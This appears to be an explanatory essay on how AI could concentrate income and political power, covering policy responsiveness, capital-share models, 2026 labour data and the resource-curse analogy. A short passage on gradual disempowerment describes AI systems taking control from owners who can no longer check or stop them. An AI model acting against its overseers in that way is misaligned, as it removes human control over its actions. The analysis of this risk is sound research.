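Rich people may also get their way inside a democracy whose institutions look sound. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book, Acemoglu and Robinson say that some citizens have more influence than others and can lobby or bribe as well as vote. The most famous attempt to measure this is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page.

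Gilens and Page used 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in US policy between 1981 and 2002. For each one they estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured. After accounting for the views of the affluent and the interest groups, Gilens and Page found that the views of people in the middle made almost no difference to whether a change was adopted.

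The two income groups usually want the same things, although news reports took the original findings to mean that ordinary Americans have no say. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 questions, or 89.6%. The rich won 98 of the 185 disagreements (53%) and the middle won 87 (47%), a difference small enough to be chance.

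The rich had a clearer advantage in getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the rich favoured and 26% of those that only the middle favoured. The rich also won some liberal policies, such as access to the abortion pill RU-486, which a majority of them supported and a majority of the middle opposed. The poor did worse than either group, mostly because the other two could block what the poor wanted.

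In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), the political scientist Peter Enns argued that policy ends up roughly where middle-income people would put it even when their level of support differs from that of the affluent. If 75% of the affluent and 60% of middle-income people favour a change, a government that listens only to the affluent will still please most middle-income people. Gilens answered that this is "democracy by coincidence", in which people get what they want only as long as the affluent happen to want it too.

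Gilens's answer matters for AI because the agreement may depend on a shared economy. A highly paid engineer and a modestly paid clerk both want plenty of jobs and good schools. If owners no longer needed workers, that agreement could end, and it would become clear whether people in the middle had any influence of their own.

In a newer article, which the statistician Andrew Gelman discusses in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026), Enns argues that the original result was partly a statistical illusion. Gilens had looked at policies on which income groups differed, including some that the affluent liked more and some that the poor liked more. Combining the two kinds can hide a pattern that exists within each, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. The following invented numbers show how.

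| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

Within each pair, adoption becomes more likely as support among the poor rises. But across all four policies, the chance of adoption averages 30% at every level of their support, so their views appear to make no difference. Enns found this kind of pattern in the real data and concluded there is no good evidence that policymakers ignore people on low or middle incomes.

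The same numbers show why his conclusion does not necessarily follow. In the table, the chance of adoption depends only on support among the affluent. It is 20% when 30% of them are in favour, 30% when 50% are, and 40% when 70% are. The poor seem to have influence within each pair only because their support rises along with that of the affluent. In the real data, however, Enns reports that policies the affluent liked more than the poor did were more likely to become law even at the same level of affluent support. Influence by the affluent alone would not produce that gap, and Enns says that researchers still need to explain it. Gelman accepts the statistical point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, since few people thought that ordinary voters had no influence at all.

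None of this research measures the influence of people as rich as the main owners of AI companies. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, roughly what a senior teacher and a nurse earn together in some American cities. Surveys also ask mostly about proposals that are already under discussion, and great wealth may have its largest effect on which proposals get discussed at all. The data stop in 2002, long before AI companies began spending on politics. Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright interviewed 83 wealthy people in the Chicago area for a study published in 2013. They were much less willing than the general public to support government spending on jobs and incomes for others, the help most people would need if machines replaced their work.

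## How much income would go to the owners of AI, 2013–2026

How many people would need such help depends on how much of a country's income still reached them as wages. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next unless a war, heavy taxes or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. The rich save a larger part of their income than the poor and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Piketty attributed this to better managers and a wider choice of investments.

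By Meade's formula, concentrated ownership makes incomes very unequal only if capital earns a large part of all income. In rich countries the capital share has historically ranged from 20% to 40%, and Piketty expected it to grow as the rich accumulated more. Most economists disagreed. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the standard objection that capital needs labour. A carpenter has two hands, so a third hammer adds less than the first two. As owners accumulate equipment, each piece earns less, while wages rise because every worker has more to work with. If the return falls fast enough, owners as a group end up with less income than before.

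### A formula for the capital share

The share of income that would go to the owners of AI depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, σ is about 2. If they use only 6% more, σ is about 0.6.

Economists often assume that the elasticity is constant, and that workers and machines each earn what one more of them would add to output. The capital share *s* is then

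*s* = *aK*ʳ / (*aK*ʳ + (1 − *a*)*L*ʳ), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here *K* is the amount of capital, *L* is the amount of labour, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how heavily production relies on capital. More capital per worker raises the capital share if the elasticity is above 1 (*r* is positive), lowers it if the elasticity is below 1 (*r* is negative), and leaves it unchanged if the elasticity is exactly 1.

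Suppose the capital share starts at 35%. Owners then receive $35 for every $65 that workers receive, a ratio of 0.54. If capital per worker rises tenfold, the formula multiplies this ratio by 10ʳ. With an elasticity of 1.5, *r* is one third and 10ʳ is about 2.15, so the ratio rises to 1.16 and the capital share to 54%. The table gives the results for other elasticities, along with the change in each group's total income.

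| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Total wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 2.2 times as high | half as high |
| 1 | 35% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1.5 | 54% | 2 times as high | 4.2 times as high |
| 3 | 71% | 1.5 times as high | 7 times as high |

At an elasticity of 0.6, owners have ten times as much capital but earn half as much from it. Piketty's critics had this case in mind. Wages rise in every row, so a falling labour share does not by itself make workers poorer.

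Most evidence points to a low elasticity. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that firmly supports this view, at least for the United States. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour was scarcer than capital. Piketty's main evidence for a high elasticity was that Britain and France had relatively little capital in the mid-twentieth century and also a lower capital share. But both governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years, and other economists have found the opposite pattern after excluding housing and allowing for wear and tear.

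All these estimates describe economies whose machines needed people to run them.

### Trammell and Patel's forecast

Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. A hammer needs someone to use it, whereas a sufficiently capable robot can work alone and help build more robots. A shortage of labour would then no longer hold back production. Extra machines would stay useful as their numbers grew, and the share of income going to capital would climb towards 100%. This would not happen if AI were very productive but some important goods and services still required people. Demand for those people would soar, and labour's share could even rise.

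The US Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If nearly all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Rau and Stokes's estimates of how inequality affects the risk of democratic erosion come from far more equal countries, so they are a poor guide to what would happen at 0.75.

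But Americans do not all hold the same assets. About a quarter have no wealth after subtracting their debts, and the poorest half keep about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes. Company shares would probably gain much more from automation than ordinary houses, which don't help produce chips or robots. Trammell and Patel put the Gini coefficient for share ownership at well over 0.9. In 2023 the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the publicly traded shares that households held, and the bottom half owned 1%. If all income came from capital and people owned capital in those proportions, the wealthiest 1% would receive more than half of the country's income.

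The companies that grow fastest may not offer shares to the public. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel expect this shift to continue because more of a company's value lies in technology that outsiders find hard to judge and that would lose value if the company explained it. A sovereign wealth fund can pay experts to examine a private AI developer before investing, but someone saving for retirement usually cannot invest in one directly. Ordinary savers can invest in some developers indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI could also make private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that this would close the gap completely.

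If everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, inequality would settle at a very high level, with a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95. They expect inequality to keep growing instead, because some people will always save more than others. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and earn 10% a year. One saves 90% of its income and the other saves 50%, so their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year. The thrifty family is more than six times as rich after 50 years and 42 times as rich after 100. When capital needs labour, the thrifty family's investments lower returns and raise the other family's wages, but under full automation this offsetting effect disappears.

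New entrepreneurs now displace some of the old rich, but that would end when machines did the entrepreneurs' work. Rich families also lose money through careless heirs, but owners could guard against this with trusts that limit what their descendants can spend. Almost everything would eventually belong to people who started out very rich, saved most of their income and invested for long-term growth, or to their heirs.

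Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich countries, partly because they could import machinery and give it to workers who had been producing very little. Investors who don't need workers would have no reason to look for countries with many of them. A country with oil or minerals might still attract data centres and robot factories, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

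Much of this forecast follows almost automatically if capital can replace labour completely. It also assumes that governments do little to redistribute capital, though Trammell and Patel themselves want a steep global tax on it.

### Whether the capital share would reach 100%

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht replies that the capital share can rise a lot without reaching 100%. He thinks it plausible that AI will push the elasticity above 1 and the capital share to 60% or 70%. But as long as workers earn something, the share approaches 100% only if capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour.

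Under the formula, with an elasticity of 3, capital per worker would have to increase about 2,500-fold to raise the capital share from 35% to 99%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the increase would have to be about six million-fold. If capital per worker grew by 10% a year, the first increase would take 82 years and the second 164. Trammell and Patel expect much faster growth once robots build robots, and their title refers to the next century, so these figures do not refute their argument. But there could still be a long period in which owners receive most income and workers receive a good deal of it.

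Albrecht also doubts that the growth would continue for so long. People add to capital only while the return rewards them for postponing consumption, and he assumes they want 3–5% a year. The return must also make up for the value that machines lose. Rapid progress makes this loss large, because a chip that still works is worth much less once a better one is on sale. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3%, a machine that costs $100 must earn about $33 a year. Every additional machine must earn as much, however many already exist. Once an extra machine would earn less, people stop adding to the stock, and the capital share might level off at 70% or 80%.

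Diminishing returns would make such a stopping point more likely. Robots need land, energy and materials, and an extra robot adds less when those are scarce. Returns could also diminish because customers have less use for each extra product, so the trillionth chip could work as well as the first and still be worth less. A shortage of land would not necessarily help workers, though, because landowners could collect the extra income.

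The argument from obsolescence also has a weakness. Chips go out of date because newer ones do more for the same money, so the economy's useful computing power could keep growing even if investors replaced every chip within a few years. Albrecht recognises that savers would need a lower return if machines became easier to produce, and he says he does not know which forces will prove stronger. His main complaint is that Trammell and Patel conclude directly from easy substitution that labour would earn nothing.

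Whether owners receive 80% of income or all of it makes only a moderate difference to inequality. It could matter more for political leverage if the remaining 20% went to people who could still halt the economy, such as power line repair crews.

### Work that people want other people to do

Labour could also keep a substantial share of income because customers prefer work done by people. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), the technology analyst Ben Thompson points out that agriculture employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and employs about 1% now. Machines took over the farm work, and people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have described. Thompson gives podcasting as an example.

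Thompson expects future jobs to depend on people's interest in one another. Listeners enjoy a host's mistakes and opinions because they belong to a particular person. He thinks cheap, flawless AI pictures may make human art more desirable, and that people will still want human partners and spend money to impress them. He also notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps full of human-made content. One app's ranking is weak evidence of what people will want in a hundred years, but his general point does not depend on it.

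Trammell and Patel have a partial answer. Full automation, in their sense, can leave people in some jobs, as long as each human service has a machine-made alternative that customers regard as reasonably similar. Customers then would not spend a growing share of their income on the human version as the machine version becomes cheap. Thompson is in effect predicting that they will.

The disagreement is therefore about how people spend as they grow richer. If they always spent a fifth of their income on live music, conversation and care from other people, workers would receive about a fifth of national income however rich the country became. If they wanted only a fixed amount of these services, labour's share would fall towards zero as output grew. Nobody has good evidence about how people would spend at such levels of wealth.

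Thompson's world could also resemble the one Meade feared, in which most people compete for jobs as servants to the owners. A musician who plays for a few very rich families has an income, but those families could hire another musician. Thompson doubts that it would matter much who owned the robots if the robots could satisfy everyone's material wants, or that today's property law would survive such a change.

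### Wages under artificial general intelligence

In *We Won't Be Missed*, Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out what people would earn if computers could do any job. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to do all economically valuable work with computing power, including physical work through computer-controlled machines. The limited supply of computing power at any moment would still restrict how widely this knowledge is used.

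Because computing power is scarce, human work still has value. Suppose it takes $40,000 worth of computing power a year to do a bookkeeper's job. An employer would pay a bookkeeper up to that much, because hiring one frees the computing power to be sold or used for something else. In Restrepo's model, wages therefore don't fall to zero but settle at the value of the computing power that would replace the worker.

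Wages also stop rising with the economy. Suppose human work is worth 30 and the work of computers is worth 70, so labour's share of income is 30%. If computing power then grows tenfold, computers produce 700 and people still produce 30. Labour's share falls to about 4%, though no one's wage has changed. Restrepo assumes that computing power grows without limit, so labour's share approaches zero.

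Some jobs might stay entirely human. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from "accessory" work, which does not. Energy production, logistics and national defence are probably bottlenecks, while accessory work might include the arts, hospitality and religious life. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, since a fixed number of people would otherwise hold back growth. They may never do some accessory work, because enough people already do it that automating it would waste computing power. Employment in those jobs would be better protected than pay, which would be less than the cost of the computing needed to replace the workers.

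Restrepo nevertheless finds that total wages would end up higher than before AGI. If one worker in a hundred moved to a district without AGI, they could all do their old work there for their old pay. If they had been earning less than that outside the district, the move would raise the economy's total output. In an efficient market no such gains remain, so total wages outside the district must be at least as high as the old ones.

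The proof has two limits. The workers in the district need land, energy and other resources, and they could not return to their old standard of living if data centres had bought these up or made them much more expensive. The proof also covers only total wages, so many individuals could still lose.

Pay could also drop suddenly during the transition if computers are plentiful and automating each job depends only on discovering how. People in the jobs that prove hardest to automate could meanwhile earn far more than before, though another discovery could end that. If computing power is the main constraint instead, automation spreads gradually and total wages do not fall along the way.

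How soon such an economy could arrive depends on how much computing power human work takes. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ in early 2023. By those figures, the world's computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion brains would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power as existed then. Much less might be enough, because an accounting program does not have to reproduce everything an accountant's brain does, but needing less computing power would also mean lower wages for accountants.

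Restrepo's model corrects the claim in Albrecht's essay that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. In the model, machines eventually become perfect substitutes, at least for bottleneck work, yet people still earn wages because computing power remains scarce. But Restrepo assumes that capital can grow without limit, which Albrecht questions. If computing power stopped growing, labour would keep a fixed share of income.

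Restrepo adds that if half the population stopped working in such an economy, nobody would notice. A general strike would therefore achieve nothing, even if people had jobs and earned more than they do today.

### The American labour share in 2026

American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This was the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026). Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the same quarter, a broader measure that counts all income earned from production in the country. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929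 in which workers received less than half of that income.

Hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation in the year to the third quarter, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Profits per unit of output at companies outside finance rose by 18.7%. The table above shows higher wages and a lower labour share for elasticities over 1, but this pattern can have other causes. Machines may take over people's tasks, which changes *a* in the formula and not the elasticity. Companies with few competitors may raise their prices without raising wages, which the formula leaves out. *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, discusses both kinds of explanation.

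Some of the output that does not go to workers covers the cost of replacing worn-out and outdated equipment, so it is not profit. AI chips lose value much faster than factories or offices. A boom in data centres can therefore lower the labour share without raising owners' profits as much.

Labour's share had been falling for years before companies began using chatbots, which is another reason not to attribute the whole decline to AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

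In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026), the economist Paul Krugman accepts that the decline began earlier but expects AI to speed it up. He argues that this is mainly because spending on AI is crowding out investment in almost every other part of the economy, especially housing and manufacturing, rather than because chatbots are replacing office workers. A data centre employs far fewer people than a factory or office building that costs the same. Krugman therefore expects demand for labour and wages to grow more slowly, and wages might even fall after inflation, but he does not expect mass unemployment.

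AI could reduce labour's share in this way even if it never did anyone's job well. The effect might also be temporary, since a slowdown in AI spending would free money for other kinds of investment. A falling labour share is therefore weak evidence for the permanent change that Trammell and Patel have in mind, because this effect could also cause it.

### White-collar hiring and pay

Evidence that AI is replacing workers should appear first in the jobs where people use it most. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5%) fewer than it would have if they had kept growing as they did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest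 of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

The researchers say companies never hired these people, rather than laying them off. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the broader economy, it had barely changed.

That contrast is the best evidence in the report that AI is involved, but it is not conclusive. The researchers mention two other causes, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Software and other office-based industries hired heavily in that boom and also adopted AI early, so a return to normal hiring could look much like an effect of AI. The estimate of 1.5 million missing jobs also assumes that office employment would otherwise have followed its earlier trend for seven more years.

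By contrast, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the occupations that use AI most, and no detectable effect on employment. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, compared pay and employment in 321 occupations before and after 2023. They used records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude to identify the occupations with high AI use. They suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

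The decline was largest among low earners, reaching 24.3% for service workers, and the highest earners showed no significant effect. We would not expect this pattern if AI were mainly replacing well-paid office staff. Other changes after 2023 could also explain the decline if they affected the same occupations. The study and the Burning Glass report could both be right, since Edlich and Slok's data end in 2025 and the missing white-collar jobs may be in occupations that use AI only a little. But researchers do not yet agree on whether AI has reduced employment, pay, both or neither.

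Edlich and Slok estimate the lost wages at $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and they consider this figure cautious. US corporate profits grew by $400.9 billion, at an annual rate, in the second quarter of 2026 alone, about 14 times as much. Even if AI caused the whole loss, lower pay in these occupations would explain very little of the recent rise in profits.

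## Whether automation takes away ordinary people's bargaining power, 2014–2026

If machines replaced most workers, people could lose their wages and the power to strike. Many writers on AI also argue that governments and employers have looked after ordinary people because they needed them, and might stop once they didn't. The recent version of this argument was first made about soldiers.

### Robot armies and the "useless class"

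In *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2014) suggested that ordinary people may owe their freedom to the gun. In 1400 the best soldier was a nobleman who had spent his life learning to shoot from horseback. Firearms let a farmer with two weeks' training kill him, so rulers came to need mass support to win wars. Even Stalin and Mao had to win over the public. Once armed drones cost less than infantry, Smith argued, the rich would no longer have to fear everyone else. They could then refuse to pay the taxes that might support people who had lost their jobs to robots. *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, the version of the essay on the news site Quartz, compares such an economy with Saudi Arabia's, where oil funds the government, which works hard to prevent revolt.

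Firearms have not always brought political freedom. Louis XIV of France had hundreds of thousands of soldiers with firearms, but they had no power to vote him out. Smith himself lists the printing press, capitalism and the sailing ship as other possible causes of freedom. The economist Arnold Kling, in *If you are worried about inequality now*, thought it unlikely that the future would consist simply of drone owners repressing everyone else.

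The historian Yuval Noah Harari also applied the argument to workers. In *Death Is Optional* (2015), a conversation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, he argued that vaccines and antibiotics reached nearly everyone in the twentieth century because states needed healthy soldiers and factory workers. If that need ended, mass medicine might end too, though Harari called this a possibility, not a prophecy. He said AI could replace people without matching all their abilities. A taxi driver can do many things that a self-driving car cannot, but the passenger only wants to get across town. Kahneman recalled worrying about computers displacing people when he was a student, more than fifty years earlier, and said it had not been an immediate problem then.

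In a later essay published by TED, Harari wrote of a "useless class" of people who would be unemployable as well as unemployed. In The Living Library's *Reboot for the AI revolution*, an extract from another of his essays, he writes that twentieth-century socialists taught workers to turn their economic power into political influence, but that people without economic power might have to "struggle against irrelevance rather than exploitation". The newspaper column *A frightening world of tomorrow* (2019) quotes a harsher passage, in which elites uncouple the third-class carriages and travel on with first class only.

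The need for workers and soldiers cannot fully explain why governments pay for people's health care. They also pay for the care of pensioners, who can vote but will never fight or work again.

### From lost jobs to lost influence

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine develop these warnings into an argument about incentives. They give two reasons why governments and companies invest in people: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. Full automation would remove the first reason, and Drago and Laine expect the second to weaken as well.

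They imagine a company that can buy an AI system to do a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. Large office-based companies are shaped like pyramids, with many junior staff and few senior ones, and AI replaces the staff from the bottom up:

1. The company hires fewer beginners but dismisses nobody.
2. It stops hiring beginners and hires fewer people for the level above.
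3. It abolishes the most junior posts, perhaps when a recession gives it a reason for layoffs.
4. AI does almost all the work, including most of the management.
5. Only the top executives remain.
6. The board of directors replaces them too.

Companies that delay automation lose business to competitors that adopt it. Regulation, unions, high costs or sceptical managers could slow the process. Drago and Laine call the last step speculative. The shortage of entry-level jobs in American industries that use AI widely is consistent with the first step, though it may have other causes. Factory and construction workers would keep their jobs until robots improved.

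Governments would then get their revenue from different sources. In 2022 taxes on companies provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. Drago and Laine suggest that the curse will have taken hold when rich countries' revenues look more like Saudi Arabia's. A government in that position gains no revenue by educating children or supporting the unemployed. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to pay for them. Governments would also have less reason to protect free speech and fair courts, which they protect partly to make their people more productive.

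Exceptionally talented people would also lose leverage. Today even very rich investors struggle to hire them, because they are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their work than about money. With AI, anyone who could afford the computers could run any number of copies of an AI as capable as a star researcher. Investors would no longer need brilliant outsiders, so those outsiders could no longer gain power by founding companies.

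Owners could also do without ordinary customers by trading with one another. An owner who wanted to settle Mars, for example, would buy rockets, energy and robots, and the companies that supplied them would not need to sell to the public.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a government with no financial reason to invest in its people has no other reason to do so. A government that earns nothing from schools will still fund them if voters can remove it, and Drago and Laine accept that democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. Their argument is stronger for dictatorships. Rulers who feared revolt have sometimes provided generous welfare, as in Oman, but they can withdraw such concessions later, and AI could help them discover plots early.

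### Gradual disempowerment

The intelligence curse still has winners. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might leave no human being in charge.

In their view, people influence both markets and states partly because neither can run without them. City residents can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living supplying it, and the residents can pay for it because someone needs their work. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy. If AI did the work, most households would lose their wages, and businesses would sell to whoever still had money, which might include AI systems buying for other companies.

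Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas needed people to spread them and a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. AI could spread ideas without human followers. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot took on a moody and sometimes hostile character called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, but the character had spread partly because machines reproduced it so easily.

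States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. They cite South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in education and democracy followed about two generations later. A state that replaced its officials with AI could work faster and with less corruption, and rival states would be under pressure to copy it. People could still vote while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

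Fixing a problem in one of these systems can cause a problem in another. Suppose wages collapse and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. People could still buy food, but the government would have more power over them, because they would live on its payments and it would no longer need their taxes.

Competition could take control away from the owners too. Suppose one company's owners review every important decision, while a rival's owners leave everything to AI. If AI decides faster and better, the rival takes business from the cautious company. The owners still in business would hold shares in companies whose decisions they could not follow. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

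Shareholders leave most decisions to managers but keep control because they can replace them. AI owners could likewise leave decisions to AI, and would lose control only if they could not tell when it was acting against their interests or could not stop it. In that case, the owners' rule would be temporary, and AI would rule after them.

### Oil and democracy

No government has ever been able to do without its people's work. Rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil, have come closest.

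Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 on a scale from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He controlled for income, religion, earlier form of government and OECD membership. A country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost 1.5 points because of its oil. Oil did the most harm in poor countries. If a country of 20 million people with an average income of $800 began exporting $10 billion of oil a year, Ross's model predicted that it would lose 0.93 points within five years, compared with 0.16 if its average income were $8,000. Large oil discoveries had no discernible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

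Ross considered several explanations for oil's harmful effect on democracy. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for larger security forces. Growth based on oil may also fail to produce the social changes that usually help democracy. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many more people, did not have the same effect. This fits the idea that rulers listen to people whose work they need. But crop money goes mostly to private growers, while oil money goes mostly to the state, so the difference in employment may not be the cause.

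Oil countries also differ from others in their history and culture. Ross reported in a note that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself over time. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo gave this problem much more weight in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Using data going back to 1800, they found no general tendency for oil or minerals to hold back democracy. Of 53 countries that relied on such resources, they thought only eight might have suffered politically.

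In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed these data and concluded that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross argue that a few foreign companies took most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Rulers could then spend the money on staying in power. The result holds for any cutoff year from 1982 to 1990. But it may partly reflect something else about the Middle East, where many of the largest producers are located and few countries became democracies after 1980.

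Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that the region's oil-rich countries have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. He argues that a government with oil has less need to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear elections.

The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that oil helps dictatorships last, which Ross also reached in his later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013). It does not show that oil destroys established democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, in which most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

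Norway, a stable democracy since 1905, saved its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion by 2025, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was a much milder test of oil wealth's political effects than the Gulf states, since its fuel exports equaled about 13% of national output in 1995, compared with 46% in Kuwait.

The political scientist Jill Crystal found that rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to local merchants after the discovery of oil. The reverse may have happened in Jordan, where pressure for political representation grew in the 1980s as foreign aid and money from workers abroad fell. John Waterbury doubts that taxes have much to do with political accountability. He observes that heavy taxation in the Middle East has often provoked revolts, but the rebels did not demand democracy.

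The Gulf states also show that useful workers can lack bargaining power. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the people in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work in private companies, yet they have almost no political say. Citizens, whose work matters much less to the economy, receive generous benefits. Foreign workers have little leverage because employers can easily replace them. Rulers have more reason to satisfy citizens, who might turn against them and cannot easily be replaced. AI could weaken workers in the same way long before full automation, because the threat of replacement is enough to undermine a strike.

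### How far AI resembles oil

Like an oil company, an AI company can earn a great deal with few employees. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states living on taxes from AI would lose their incentive to look after their citizens, as rentier states have. The paper overstates the comparison in saying that most people in states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is true of neither country.

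Oil revenue made rulers less dependent on their people, but AI profits belong to private companies unless the state taxes or takes them. Andersen and Ross argue that oil did not hold back democracy while foreign companies kept the profits. This is only mildly reassuring about AI because many AI owners, unlike those oil companies, live in the countries they might want to influence. If wages disappeared, a government would depend on a few large taxpayers. They could threaten to move or stop investing, so the owners might gain more power than the rulers did.

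AI also needs constant investment. An oil field can produce for decades, but chips go out of date within a few years and companies have to keep training new models. The engineers and electricians who do this work have leverage only until machines can replace them. Drago and Laine think AI is the more dangerous resource in the long run because it will not run out. Saudi Arabia has to prepare for lower oil income, and it has tried to reform its treatment of women as it develops other industries. A government funded by AI would have much less reason to develop its people's skills.

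Oil produces rent because it can sell for far more than it costs to extract, and exporting countries have worked together to keep the price high. If several companies sold similar AI models, competition would push prices down towards costs, and there might be little rent for a government to live on. Competition between countries is more worrying. Drago and Laine fear that a country that taxed AI companies to give everyone an income would fall behind its rivals. But a country whose output grew tenfold could keep everyone at today's average standard of living with a tenth of that output or less, though its government might begrudge even that during an arms race.

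### Whether people could act in time

Most leading AI companies are in democracies, where people can vote for protection while their work still matters. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to tax AI now, while they still have an incentive to do so. Legislators have at least begun to discuss the problem. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of AI and work in 33 parliaments, describes a politics that includes preparing workers for change as well as compensating people who lose their jobs.

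Whether voters act in time depends heavily on the speed of automation. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise early in automation and collapse shortly before machines can do everything. Voters would feel richest just before they lost their bargaining power. Americans would vote in at least seven presidential elections before the collapse if wages rose for three decades, but might not vote in any if wages rose for only three years.

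People may also react to what they expect AI to do. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse, as though society would slide into disaster without serious opposition. Just as depositors who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, people who fear AI could cause strikes, bans or political upheaval well before it replaced most workers. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". He has good grounds for expecting conflict, but we cannot infer from them who would win. In reply to a similar objection, Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, making resistance harder over time.

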